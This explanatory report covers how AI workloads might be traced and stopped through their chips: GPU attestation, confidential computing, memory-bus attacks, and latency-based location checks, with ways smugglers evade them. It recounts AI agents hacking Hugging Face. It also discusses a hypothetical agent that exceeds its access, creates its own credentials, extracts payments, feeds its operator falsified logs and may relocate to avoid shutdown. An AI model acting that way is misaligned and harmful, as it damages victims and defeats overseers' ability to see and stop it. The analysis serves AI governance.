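# Tracing and containing AI workloads through the chips they run on: methods, obstacles and feasibility

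## What tracing and containing an AI workload through its hardware means

Large AI models run on accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI and are usually called GPUs or chips. An AI workload is the job these chips are doing, such as training a model or running a finished one. Tracing a workload through its hardware means using the chips, with the keys, counters and low-level software inside them, to find out which machines run which model and for whom. Containing a workload means using the same parts to restrict a model to chosen machines, cut it off or stop it.

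In February 2024, a University of Cambridge press notice, *Artificial intelligence*, summarised nineteen researchers' argument that chips are the part of AI that governments can most easily control. Somebody has to physically possess a chip, and a handful of companies dominate the supply, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms without limit. The researchers suggested a registry of chips, a unique identifier for each chip, monitoring of workloads and remote disabling. They called these ideas exploratory and warned that a registry could create a black market in untraceable "ghost chips".

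### What lies between a model and the silicon

A trained model is stored as files of numbers called weights, and anyone with a readable copy can run the model. A program has to load the weights from disk into the memory of one or more chips and feed them inputs. Each running copy is called a model instance. One set of weights can support thousands of instances at once, in different buildings and under different owners.

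A single instance of a large model rarely fits on one chip. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at one byte each, needs 400 gigabytes of memory for the weights alone, and one version of NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80. Engineers therefore shard the model, splitting its weights and its work across several chips. Five H100s would just hold the weights, with no room for anything else, so a server with eight is more realistic. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that the strongest systems run across many machines and have no single plug that would shut them down.

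The server that holds the chips also has an ordinary processor, which runs the operating system and the driver, the program that passes work to the accelerators. Cloud servers often run a hypervisor beneath the operating system, software that divides one physical server into virtual machines so that several customers, or tenants, can share it. The accelerators themselves are not always shared. NVIDIA's *Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* lists a mode called "single GPU pass-through", in which one virtual machine gets a whole chip. The cloud company then knows which tenant has which chip but does not routinely see what the tenant does with it.

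Firmware is low-level software from the chipmaker that runs on the chip itself and determines at start-up what the chip will accept. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the start-up sequence on Hopper and Blackwell, two recent generations of NVIDIA chips. A small security processor starts first, from memory that nobody can rewrite, and begins the checks that other firmware must pass before it can run. This fixed starting point is the chip's root of trust. NVIDIA has built authentication of start-up firmware into its data-centre chips since the Volta V100, and later generations added encrypted firmware and a way to revoke old versions. So a chip's owner does not fully control it. They can load any model, but they cannot replace the firmware with their own version without breaking the chip's security.

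| Layer | What it is | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that make up the model | The developer, until it hands over a copy |
| Model instance | One running copy, often on several chips | The tenant who started it |
| Operating system and driver | Software that passes work to the chips | The tenant, inside its virtual machine |
| Hypervisor and server | The physical machine and its division among tenants | The cloud company |
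| Firmware and root of trust | Start-up code and keys in the chip | The chipmaker |
| Data centre | Building, power and network links | The data-centre operator, which may be a different company from the cloud |

### Hashes, signatures and encryption

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, computed by a function that turns an input of any length into a number of fixed length. SHA-384, for example, returns 384 bits, usually written as 96 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives a hash that looks unrelated, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Someone who knows the SHA-384 hash of an approved piece of firmware can therefore check a copy by comparing 96 characters instead of the whole program. Hashes are less useful for tracing models because they match only exact copies. Fine-tuning (training a finished model a little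 further on new examples) changes the weights and therefore the hash, so a developer could not use a list of its models' hashes to recognise a version that a customer had fine-tuned.

A public-key signature shows who produced a message and that nobody has altered it since. The signer generates a pair of linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have, and computes the signature from the private key and a hash of the message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the private key. NVIDIA gives components of its server systems private keys that only the component itself can use, and supplies a chain of certificates for each. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder, and the chain leads up to NVIDIA's own certificate authority.

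Signatures make attestation possible. In attestation, a chip signs a statement about its identity, firmware and settings, and an outside party, the verifier, checks the statement and accepts or rejects it. The verifier first sends a nonce, a random number used only once, which the chip must include in what it signs so that nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one. A valid signature proves only that someone used the chip's key, so an attacker who has extracted the key can sign false statements that pass the check.

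Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the right key. In its simplest form, the same key locks and unlocks the data. In public-key encryption, anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can open it, so a developer can send a secret that only one particular chip can read. Encrypted weights are useless to a thief without the key, so whoever controls the key controls access to the weights. However, chips ordinarily compute on unencrypted numbers, so a readable copy of the weights exists somewhere in the machine while the model runs. Confidential computing confines that copy to a hardware-protected area that the machine's owner cannot read, and uses attestation to prove it.

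### Four different questions

Someone who asks for "traceable" chips may want to know which chip it is, where it is, what it is running, or whether anyone can stop it. Proposals often conflate these questions, but the methods for answering them differ.

Attestation checks a chip's identity. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in the result, including the hardware model, a device identifier, whether the driver and firmware versions match their reference files, whether secure boot is on, and the nonce. These fields describe the chip and its low-level software, but none gives a location or the name of an AI model.

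Verifying a chip's identity does little to establish its location. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler who reportedly set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. The inspectors saw the chips at the declared site. An identity check over the network would have returned the same correct result before and after the move.

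CNAS proposes a timed exchange of messages between the chip and servers at known places, which puts an upper limit on how far the chip can be from those servers. The paper counts it as a merit that this check reveals nothing about what the chip is doing, but that also means the check can't identify a workload. Sending inspectors to the site wouldn't identify it either. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a forbidden computation leaves no physical trace that an inspector in a data centre could tell from a permitted one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes mechanisms on the chip, which can give direct evidence about code and data, from methods that work from outside, which all have to infer the chip's activity from measurements or from people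 and so leave room for evasion.

Stopping a workload is a separate task from identifying or locating it. A developer might recognise its own model with certainty but be unable to stop it because it runs on someone else's machines. A workload can also be stopped without being identified. CNAS describes "offline licensing", under which a chip needs an active licence that runs down as the chip works, and the chip slows or stops when the licence is used up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that even locating a chip may be unnecessary if someone can govern it remotely. Offline licensing is imprecise, however, because a lapsed licence would halt legitimate workloads, such as a hospital's model, as well as a hacker's.

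### Why demand grew in 2026

Until 2026, much of the interest came from export control. CNAS complained that US officials could not reliably tell who held AI chips after export or how they were used. In July 2026, attention shifted from chips in transit to running models.

From 11 to 13 July, AI agents (programs that take many steps towards a goal with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and, with AI help, reconstructed the course of the attack in hours. But it could not identify the model behind the attack, or tell whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or one that anybody can download.

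The agents were OpenAI's. According to Satter, Seetharaman and Cai's Reuters report, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI staff found clues in their own logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and OpenAI and Hugging Face first spoke about the attack on or around 20 July. That contact connected the attack to its source. Willison (2026), drawing on a conference talk by OpenAI in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it was responsible. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that its report contained "several inaccuracies" without specifying them, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, gives much the same interval.

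So attribution took about nine days from the first intrusion, even though the developer was also the operator and had the logs. Better chips might not have shortened this. Signed statements from every accelerator would have confirmed that OpenAI's hardware was running approved firmware, but nobody had doubted that. The investigation lacked a link between the traffic arriving at Hugging Face and a particular job on particular machines. The incident is good evidence for keeping records that make that link, but weaker evidence for any mechanism inside the chip.

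Politicians responded before such distinctions were drawn. By 24 July, DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) had reported a bill in Congress. Chipmakers also responded. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* mentions NVIDIA's Sentry, a hardware-level product for monitoring and quarantining agents, which launched on 28 September.

### A fine-tuned model on leased servers

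In the July incident, one company had built the models, was running them and held the logs. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper on cutting the power to AI systems, describes a case in which these roles are split between companies. A developer licenses the closed weights of a frontier model to a mid-sized firm for private deployment. The firm fine-tunes the model for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, a building whose operator rents out space to many companies. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no operational control over the agent or the hardware.

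Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing relationship, so no complete list of its access exists. It also starts extracting payments labelled as consulting fees. Throughout, it gives the firm falsified logs, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

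Suppose also that the servers belong to a neocloud, a cloud company that specialises in renting out AI chips, and that the neocloud is a customer of the data centre. The developer knows the base model but has never seen the machines. The firm knows what it launched but relies on the agent for information about what it is doing. The neocloud can say which servers it bills to the firm, the data centre's operator can identify the racks, and the chipmaker can confirm the identity of each chip but doesn't know who rents it. An investigator who starts from a hospital's complaint may have a few network addresses and not know the name of any of these five organisations. Colgan and colleagues put a power cut last in their sequence of responses, and they list the difficulty of physically locating the agent among five ways a shutdown order could fail. They observe that running a model takes far less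 computing than training one, so the possible sites are smaller, less visible and more numerous.

The case is plausible but not typical. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept the weights of their frontier models protected. Anthropic and OpenAI offered fine-tuning only for older or smaller models, and only through a supervised service, such as Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon's cloud. A firm that wanted its own copy would more likely use a model whose weights are free to download, and then there would be no licensing developer to contact. The case also assumes that the agent cannot quickly set itself up somewhere else. Colgan and colleagues say that some agents apparently can, and that shutting them down is unlikely to work.

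### Three kinds of opponent

A mechanism that works against one adversary may be useless against another. The mildest adversary is a careless or commercial actor, such as a mid-sized firm, that breaks rules for convenience or profit. It works through software and paperwork and never opens a server. Even this adversary can use a shell company to defeat any measure that relies on names on a form. CNAS estimates that setting up a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days, while exposing one can take investigators years.

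A well-funded private group may own its machines, hire chip engineers and spend months taking hardware apart. According to CNAS, manufacturers do not typically design commercial hardware protections to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, so features that work well in an ordinary cloud would need considerable hardening.

The hardest opponent to defend against is a state that has physical access to the chips and can also use specialised laboratories and pressure suppliers or staff. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers threats from the most capable states and concludes that existing chips are probably not secure against them. It bases this on an apparent lack of extremely rigorous testing rather than a demonstrated attack, and says it is difficult to be confident here.

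The agent on the leased servers fits none of these descriptions well. It may be better at hacking than the firm that deployed it, but it cannot attach a probe to a circuit board. Signed evidence from the chip's firmware is therefore useful against it, because that evidence comes from a layer below the software in which the agent runs. This holds only while the agent cannot break into the lower layers and has no human help. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could persuade, deceive or coerce the people around it.

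## Proving which chip is answering and what software it runs

Anyone can write a program that identifies itself over a network as an H100. Attestation guards against this by requiring a signature from a key that only the chip holds. NVIDIA publishes little about how its GPUs do this, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) gives the most detailed outside account. The team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, intercepted the traffic between NVIDIA's driver and an H100 and compared it with NVIDIA's patents. Most of the firmware is closed, so part of their account is inference. NVIDIA's patents and a talk by its engineers are inconsistent about which of the GPU's internal security processors performs attestation.

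### From a fused key to a decision

On an H100 the procedure runs roughly as follows.

1. The factory burns a private key, unique to the chip, into fuses on the silicon. Nobody can change it afterwards, and only one small security processor inside the GPU can read it. NVIDIA certifies the matching public key.
2. When the GPU starts, code that nobody can rewrite checks the first piece of firmware. Some boards carry a separate security chip, made by Microchip, that checks it as well. The driver then supplies the remaining firmware, and the GPU runs it only if it has a valid signature from NVIDIA.
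3. The GPU takes measurements, which are hashes of its firmware and settings. It mixes some of them with its fused secret to produce another key pair, the attestation key, and uses the fused key to sign a certificate for it.
4. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates that leads from the attestation key up to NVIDIA. Three of them come from the driver, which might be compromised, so the verifier throws away the top certificate it received and uses its own copy. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them.
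5. The verifier sends a nonce. The GPU returns a report that contains the nonce, 64 measurement records and the versions of the driver and firmware, all signed with the attestation key.
6. The verifier fetches NVIDIA's reference values for those versions and compares them with the measurements. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.
7. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to a "ready" state and start work.

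The third step ties the chip's signature to its firmware. A chip that started with different firmware would derive a different attestation key, so an attacker could not load an altered version and keep signing with the old key. A hostile server can deliver the firmware without doing harm because an altered copy would fail the signature check in the second step.

The verifier can be a program on the tenant's own machine or a remote service. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes both, and both depend on reference values that NVIDIA signs and publishes. Anyone can look up these values in NVIDIA's public library, which also has entries for network cards and for the switches that connect GPUs. A wiki page of the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, gives the library's address.

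NVIDIA certifies the keys, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service. A hash that matches those values proves that the chip runs NVIDIA's firmware, but not that the firmware is free of flaws or hidden functions. Outsiders can't easily check for these because they don't have the source code. This hardly matters to a cloud customer who already trusts NVIDIA, but a government that suspects NVIDIA of acting for another government would have no one else who could vouch for the chip or its firmware.

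### What the report contains

Most of the fields in NVIDIA's long list record whether a step in the check succeeded. The table groups the fields by what an investigator would want to know.

| Question | In the verified report? |
|---|---|
| Which chip is it? | Yes: hardware model and device identifier |
| Does it run approved firmware and an approved driver? | Yes: versions, and whether the measurements match |
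| Is someone able to debug it? | Yes: debugging on or off |
| Are its certificates still good? | Yes: expiry date, revocation and the reason for it |
| Which switches does it connect to? | Optional, and only in the newest version of the format |
| Which AI model is it running? | No |
| Who is the customer? | No |
| How much computing has it done? | No |

The debugging field matters because debug mode exposes information that is otherwise inaccessible. The certificate fields let a verifier reject a chip whose key NVIDIA no longer trusts, but only if someone has noticed the problem and reported it to NVIDIA.

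The report does not identify the AI model because the measurements cover the parts that start and configure the chip. The weights are loaded later as data, and the firmware copies them into memory as it would the numbers in a weather simulation. A hospital's diagnostic model and a criminal agent on identical GPUs would therefore produce the same report apart from the device identifier, the nonce and the signature. Evidence about the workload has to come from another source, such as the software that loads the weights, as a later section discusses.

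A report is also a snapshot, so a verifier who wants to know about next week has to ask again next week.

### Joining a protected processor to a protected GPU

Attestation would be of limited use to a cloud customer if the cloud company could wait for a successful check and then read the GPU's memory. Confidential computing prevents this, and on NVIDIA's chips it needs two protected areas. One is on the server's CPU, where Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP creates a confidential virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that the hypervisor never has. The other is on the GPU, where most of the memory becomes a protected region that the host cannot access.

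To test how well an H100 GPU blocks access from its host, Gu and colleagues tried to read every address in the 16-megabyte window through which the host normally controls the GPU. About 8% of the reads returned usable values with protection off, compared with 0.02% with protection on, or 1,042 of about four million locations. The researchers could not tell what those 1,042 locations do and asked NVIDIA to explain why the host needs them.

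The two areas communicate over PCIe, the ordinary connection between a processor and its expansion cards, and the host can tap that connection. Before any work starts, the driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive separate keys for each kind of traffic (44 keys in total on an H100). To send data to the GPU, the virtual machine encrypts it and puts it in a staging buffer, which is unprotected memory that both sides can reach. The GPU fetches the data, checks that nobody has changed it and decrypts it inside its protected region. Results come back the same way. A counter in each channel prevents anyone from replaying a recorded message.

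Gu and colleagues found that this design encrypts the content of the driver's commands but leaves much of the accompanying bookkeeping data unencrypted. An attacker on the host could follow which commands had run and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some. The researchers could not examine how CUDA, the closed-source NVIDIA software through which AI programs use the GPU, protects its own data. They reported their findings to NVIDIA, but did not show that an attacker could read a customer's model.

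A customer needs evidence about both the GPU and the virtual machine feeding it, because even a perfect report from the GPU doesn't show whether the virtual machine is protected. Intel's documentation describes using two independent verifiers, with Intel's service checking the processor and NVIDIA's checking the GPU. Only the processor's report includes a measurement of the software that the virtual machine started with.

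Confidential computing gives anyone tracing workloads better evidence about the machine, but it is designed to prevent the machine's owner from seeing what runs there. NVIDIA disables its own detailed profiling tools in confidential computing mode because their output could reveal protected data.

### From one chip to several

The first commercial release on Hopper protected one GPU at a time. Later software added a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives a group of connected GPUs to one tenant. It encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but, for speed, leaves NVLink, the much faster connection between GPUs, unencrypted. The data is therefore safe only if nobody else shares or taps those links. Blackwell added encryption on NVLink, so several tenants can use protected groups of GPUs in the same server.

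Some of the policy literature is out of date on confidential computing across several GPUs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026), a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, states that current GPU confidential computing does not support work spread over several GPUs. The claim comes from an earlier report by Petrie and colleagues, who expected support in the next generation. NVIDIA's documentation now lists software kits for attesting Protected PCIe systems, and two independent teams have run protected workloads or data transfers across several Blackwell chips.

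Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, worked on a server with eight B300s. They ran two protected virtual machines side by side, each with two GPUs and each able to see only its own pair, and moved data between the GPUs of a pair at 510 gigabytes per second. A software fault on the host kept them from testing all eight together. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, did use all eight GPUs of a B200 server, both to serve models and to train them. (NVIDIA's own reference page is behind too. It still describes the field for the chip's generation as accepting only Ampere and Hopper, although Yin and Wang report that B300s passed attestation.)

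Ansari is therefore out of date about single servers, which can run most large models. The broader point still holds for frontier training, which runs across hundreds or thousands of chips. Neither team measured protected traffic between servers or across a whole rack, and neither tested Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

Attestation also cannot fully verify multi-GPU protection. On the B300 server, a host program called Fabric Manager sets which GPUs can communicate with each other and programs the switches accordingly. Yin and Wang point out that a tenant can check its GPUs and see that its links work, but cannot verify Fabric Manager or the routes it has set. The machine's owner controls both. An inspector therefore could not rely on attestation to learn how many chips a developer had joined together.

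How much speed does protection cost? The published figures run from almost nothing to more than a third, depending mostly on the software.

| Work | Chips | Slowdown | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying large matrices | one B300 | 0.2% | Yin and Wang |
| Serving a model, standard software | one B200 | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Serving a model, patched software | one B200 | about 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
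| Serving models at full load, standard software | one B300 | 13–27% | Yin and Wang |
| Serving a model, tuned | four B200s | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Serving a model, tuned | eight B200s | about 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training a model | eight B200s | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

The GPU's arithmetic runs at practically full speed, and the slowdown comes from sending it commands and data. Asad and Grunseid found that every command from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because it crosses an encrypted channel. In one test, the serving software issued about 185 commands for each step of text generation, and the step grew from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Recording the commands once and letting the GPU replay them as a bundle removes most of the added delay. Yin and Wang attribute the slowdown on the B300 to a slightly different cause, many tiny copies that each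 have a fixed set-up delay. Changing one scheduling option recovered 57% of the lost speed in their main test.

Training is harder to fix because the GPUs exchange results constantly, and encryption takes 10 to 18% of the bandwidth of the links between them.

The two teams work for Confidential.ai and Phala, companies with an interest in confidential computing. The B300 figures mostly come from single runs, and Yin and Wang say they support conclusions about large effects rather than small differences. Even so, both sets of measurements show that an operator can, with some effort, serve a large model in protected mode and lose only a few per cent of its speed. Lost speed is therefore no longer a strong argument against requiring protected mode for serving large models.

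### Other makers' accelerators

The procedure described so far is NVIDIA's. To check Google's TPUs or AMD's Instinct accelerators, a verifier would need those companies' own certificates and reference values, and their reports might not contain the same fields. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) described NVIDIA's accelerator protection as the only one then entering large-scale use. It mentions Google as a cloud company that rents out protected H100s.

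AMD's established product, SEV-SNP, protects virtual machines on its CPUs, and Gu and colleagues used it alongside their NVIDIA GPUs. Ansari considers it less relevant to frontier AI because its attestation mainly covers the CPU. A registry or treaty that relied on attestation would have to account for it covering some chips better than others, or it would push evaders towards whichever accelerator was hardest to check.

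### The record of physical attacks

In October 2025, Jalen Chuang and five colleagues from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed an attack called TEE.fail (a TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the protected area in confidential computing). According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), an attacker must place a small device between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard and have control of the server's operating system. The attack takes about three minutes. The device costs about $1,000, according to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk.

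The attack extracts secret keys from Intel and AMD processors. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that these sometimes included attestation keys from fully updated machines that the vendors' checks still rated as trustworthy. Someone with such a key can sign a false statement that a protected virtual machine is running. The researchers also ran AI workloads on NVIDIA GPUs without protection, and attestation still succeeded.

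Accounts of the attack describe keys taken from processors, and none reports the extraction of the key fused into an NVIDIA GPU. The GPU's protection failed anyway because it depends on the processor. A genuine GPU can prove that it is genuine, but the processor's report is needed to prove that the GPU is connected to a protected virtual machine. The attack therefore undermines a regulator's evidence about the software around the GPU, but not the evidence about which GPU is answering.

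Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had come out a few weeks earlier and worked on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the new work extends WireTap to servers with DDR5, including those with its Xeon 6 processors, so buying newer machines didn't protect against this kind of attack.

Neither company disputed the result. Intel said the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any mitigation.

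Attacks through software have a longer record, but vendors can usually repair the flaws with an update. The Unmitigated Risk timeline includes CacheWarp, which defeated a protection in AMD's SEV-SNP in 2023, two attacks on Intel's TDX in 2024, and a flaw that Google found in February 2025 in the way AMD processors checked the signatures on their own low-level code. Gu and colleagues cite published weaknesses in TDX from every year between 2023 and 2026. Once an update is available, the verifier can refuse any machine whose attestation report shows the old version. This does not stop TEE.fail, which worked on machines that were already up to date. Revoking a stolen key would help, but only after somebody discovers the theft, and a thief who signs plausible reports gives no obvious sign of it.

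### Designed against the cloud, needed against the owner

Chipmakers mostly designed these protections for companies that rent GPUs and worry that the cloud's administrators, or someone who has hacked the hypervisor, will look at their data. These people work through software. Large clouds also have guards, access records and a business to lose, so a customer may reasonably accept the remaining risk that an employee will tamper with a memory slot. Making an ordinary server resist its owner would cost money, make repairs harder and bring in few extra customers.

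The threat model that Gu and colleagues describe for NVIDIA's system includes an attacker who taps the PCIe connection, installs different firmware on the GPU or pulls the card out of the server. It excludes one who opens the chip's package to probe the wiring inside. TEE.fail fits neither category. It doesn't require opening a chip, because the processor's memory sits in removable modules.

A GPU's memory is a harder target because it shares a package with the chip. Sources disagree about whether it is also encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* states that Hopper leaves it unprotected and Blackwell encrypts it. Yin and Wang say that access controls shield Blackwell's memory but that it is not encrypted, and they point to its nearly unchanged speed. That evidence is weak, since fast encryption hardware might also leave the speed nearly unchanged. The answer would matter for defending against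 a laboratory that can open the package.

In governance, the chip's owner is the party under suspicion. A company hiding a forbidden training run, or a government hiding one from its treaty partners, gains directly from a convincing false report, whereas a cloud company that forged one would mostly be cheating its own customers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, concludes that governance uses need protection against physical attack by well-resourced actors, possibly including states. Protection that can be defeated in three minutes with about $1,000 of equipment falls far short of that standard.

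Ansari calls the gap between commercial attestation and what governance needs substantial but narrowing. The survey suggests aiming for hardware that shows signs of tampering instead of hardware that nobody can break into, as in nuclear inspection, where seals and cameras reveal interference without preventing it. This goal is more reachable, but it requires inspectors who visit and know where to look. A device that spends three minutes in a memory slot may leave no mark on the GPU, so seals would have to cover the whole server.

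Confidential computing also suits regulators poorly because it does not guarantee availability. It protects secrecy and integrity, but Gu and colleagues note that whoever controls the host can stop the service at any time. A cloud customer whose GPU stops responding can complain or switch providers, but a regulator cannot tell whether the chip is broken, disconnected or being used somewhere else. Attestation becomes a means of control only if a rule attaches a consequence to failing to respond, which is the idea behind the location checks and expiring licences discussed in later sections.

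### Attestation and the agent on the leased servers

Commercial attestation suits the case of the fine-tuned agent fairly well, because the neocloud owns the GPUs and has no reason to forge anything, and the agent cannot physically tamper with them.

The neocloud can attest every GPU before leasing it and keep a list of device identifiers. Investigators could then establish later that the machines billed to the firm contained particular genuine chips with approved firmware. Checking again during the lease is harder because, in the procedure that Gu and colleagues describe, the request goes through the tenant's virtual machine, where the agent operates. The agent could block the request or answer with a genuine report from another GPU under its control. It could not alter a report without breaking the signature, and a substituted report would carry a device identifier that did not match the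 neocloud's list.

None of this would identify the agent, whose GPUs would pass every check, or tell the developer whether its weights were in their memory.

If the firm had switched on confidential computing, perhaps to protect its commercial secrets, the neocloud would also be unable to look inside the virtual machine to find out. It would still see how much traffic left the server and where it went. It could still shut the virtual machine down, since confidential computing does not protect a tenant against losing the machine.

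## Establishing where the chip is

Attestation doesn't show where a chip is. Export officials mostly rely on paperwork and site visits for that, but smugglers can falsify the paperwork and mislead the inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. The indictment alleges that the men set out dummy servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers in place of machines that had already gone to China, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

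A dummy server cannot sign a nonce, and the time a real chip takes to return a signed one sets an upper limit on its distance from the sender. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but the signals often don't reach chips inside a data centre. They are also easy to fake, and one team did it with about $200 of equipment, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

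### Turning a delay into a distance

A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and sends it back. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature. The messages have covered the distance between landmark and chip twice, and no signal outruns light. If *d* is the distance, *t* the total time and *c* the speed of light, then

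*d* ≤ *c* · *t* / 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 150 km of distance. If a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km. It can't be in mainland China, because the nearest part is more than 2,000 km away and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. It might still be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore.

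A smuggler might put a relay in Singapore to respond on behalf of a chip in Shanghai. Without the chip's key, the relay has to forward the nonce to Shanghai and wait for the chip's response, so the measured response time still includes the trip to Shanghai and back.

No reply can travel faster than light, so an owner who holds a reply back or sends it by a roundabout route only widens the circle in which the chip might be. Ordinary networks also delay replies. IAPS describes a packet from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km to cover a distance of about 7,500 km. It also gives average round trips from Seoul of 356 milliseconds to Shanghai and 349 milliseconds to Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far away. Since a slow reply is almost useless as evidence of location, it is sensible to put the burden of proof on the owner. If a chip can't answer within a set time,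 the regulator would treat its location as unproven and investigate.

The time the chip spends computing its signature also counts as travel time, so two milliseconds of signing would add 300 km to the radius. O'Gara and colleagues list converting response time into distance as one of the method's technical problems.

### A secure limit or a precise one

Light is slower in glass fibre, at about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to about 100 km of distance. Using that speed shrinks the circle's radius by a third, but assumes that the owner has no faster link, such as a radio or laser connection. IAPS gives an example with a landmark in Osaka and a chip that is supposed to be in Tokyo. The table converts the example's one-way times into round trips and adds the stricter limit.

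| Where the chip really is | Round trip to Osaka | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 9.3 ms | 933 km | about 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | 48.5 ms | 4,848 km | about 7,300 km |

If the calculation assumes signals travel at fibre speed, the reply from Tokyo makes a location in China implausible, but at vacuum speed the circle of possible locations reaches the Chinese coast, and an honest owner in Tokyo would fail the check. Brass and Aarne expect such failures to be common at vacuum speed, perhaps in more than half of cases. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem in this example, and the number and placement of landmarks matter more than refining the formula.

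A later document with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which draws on interviews with seven professors, proposes calibrating the system instead. Landmarks first ping each other across known distances to produce a curve that converts delay into a likely maximum distance. Several landmarks then ping the chip, typically 20 times each, and the system combines the estimates from each landmark's fastest result. The document cites studies that located machines to within about 100 km, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States.

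Calibration improves precision by assuming that the chip's traffic travels like other traffic, but an owner can break that assumption by renting dark fibre, which is spare cable reserved for private use. Replies then arrive sooner than the calibration curve predicts, so the chip looks closer than it is. For example, Kaliningrad, a Russian territory, is about 100 km from Gdansk in Poland. IAPS estimates that a line between them would rent for very roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which a serious smuggling operation could afford. Signals in dark fibre still cannot exceed the speed of light, but a landmark in Gdansk could rule out Kaliningrad on that basis only if it received a reply in under 0.7 milliseconds. The method is much better at distinguishing Singapore from China than at determining which side of a nearby border a chip is on.

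*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test on a cloud GPU in which round-trip times ruled out nine of eleven false locations and were consistent with the true one. One of the 169 probes that responded gave a physically impossible result because its operator had registered it in the wrong place. The test covered wrong addresses but not attempts by an owner to distort the timing.

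### How a smuggler could still get round it

Timing the response measures the distance to the private key, which is normally inside the chip. Someone who copied the key could leave a small computer in Singapore to sign every nonce within a millisecond while the GPU worked in Shenzhen. The published attacks described in the previous section took keys from processors, not from NVIDIA's GPUs. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers (*Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025) that NVIDIA's key is on the silicon itself, very small and difficult to remove. Removing it would take highly specialised tools, which a state might well have.

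*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that better physical protection for this key would make location checks much more trustworthy than they can be on existing chips. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by measurable quirks in its hardware instead of a key. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

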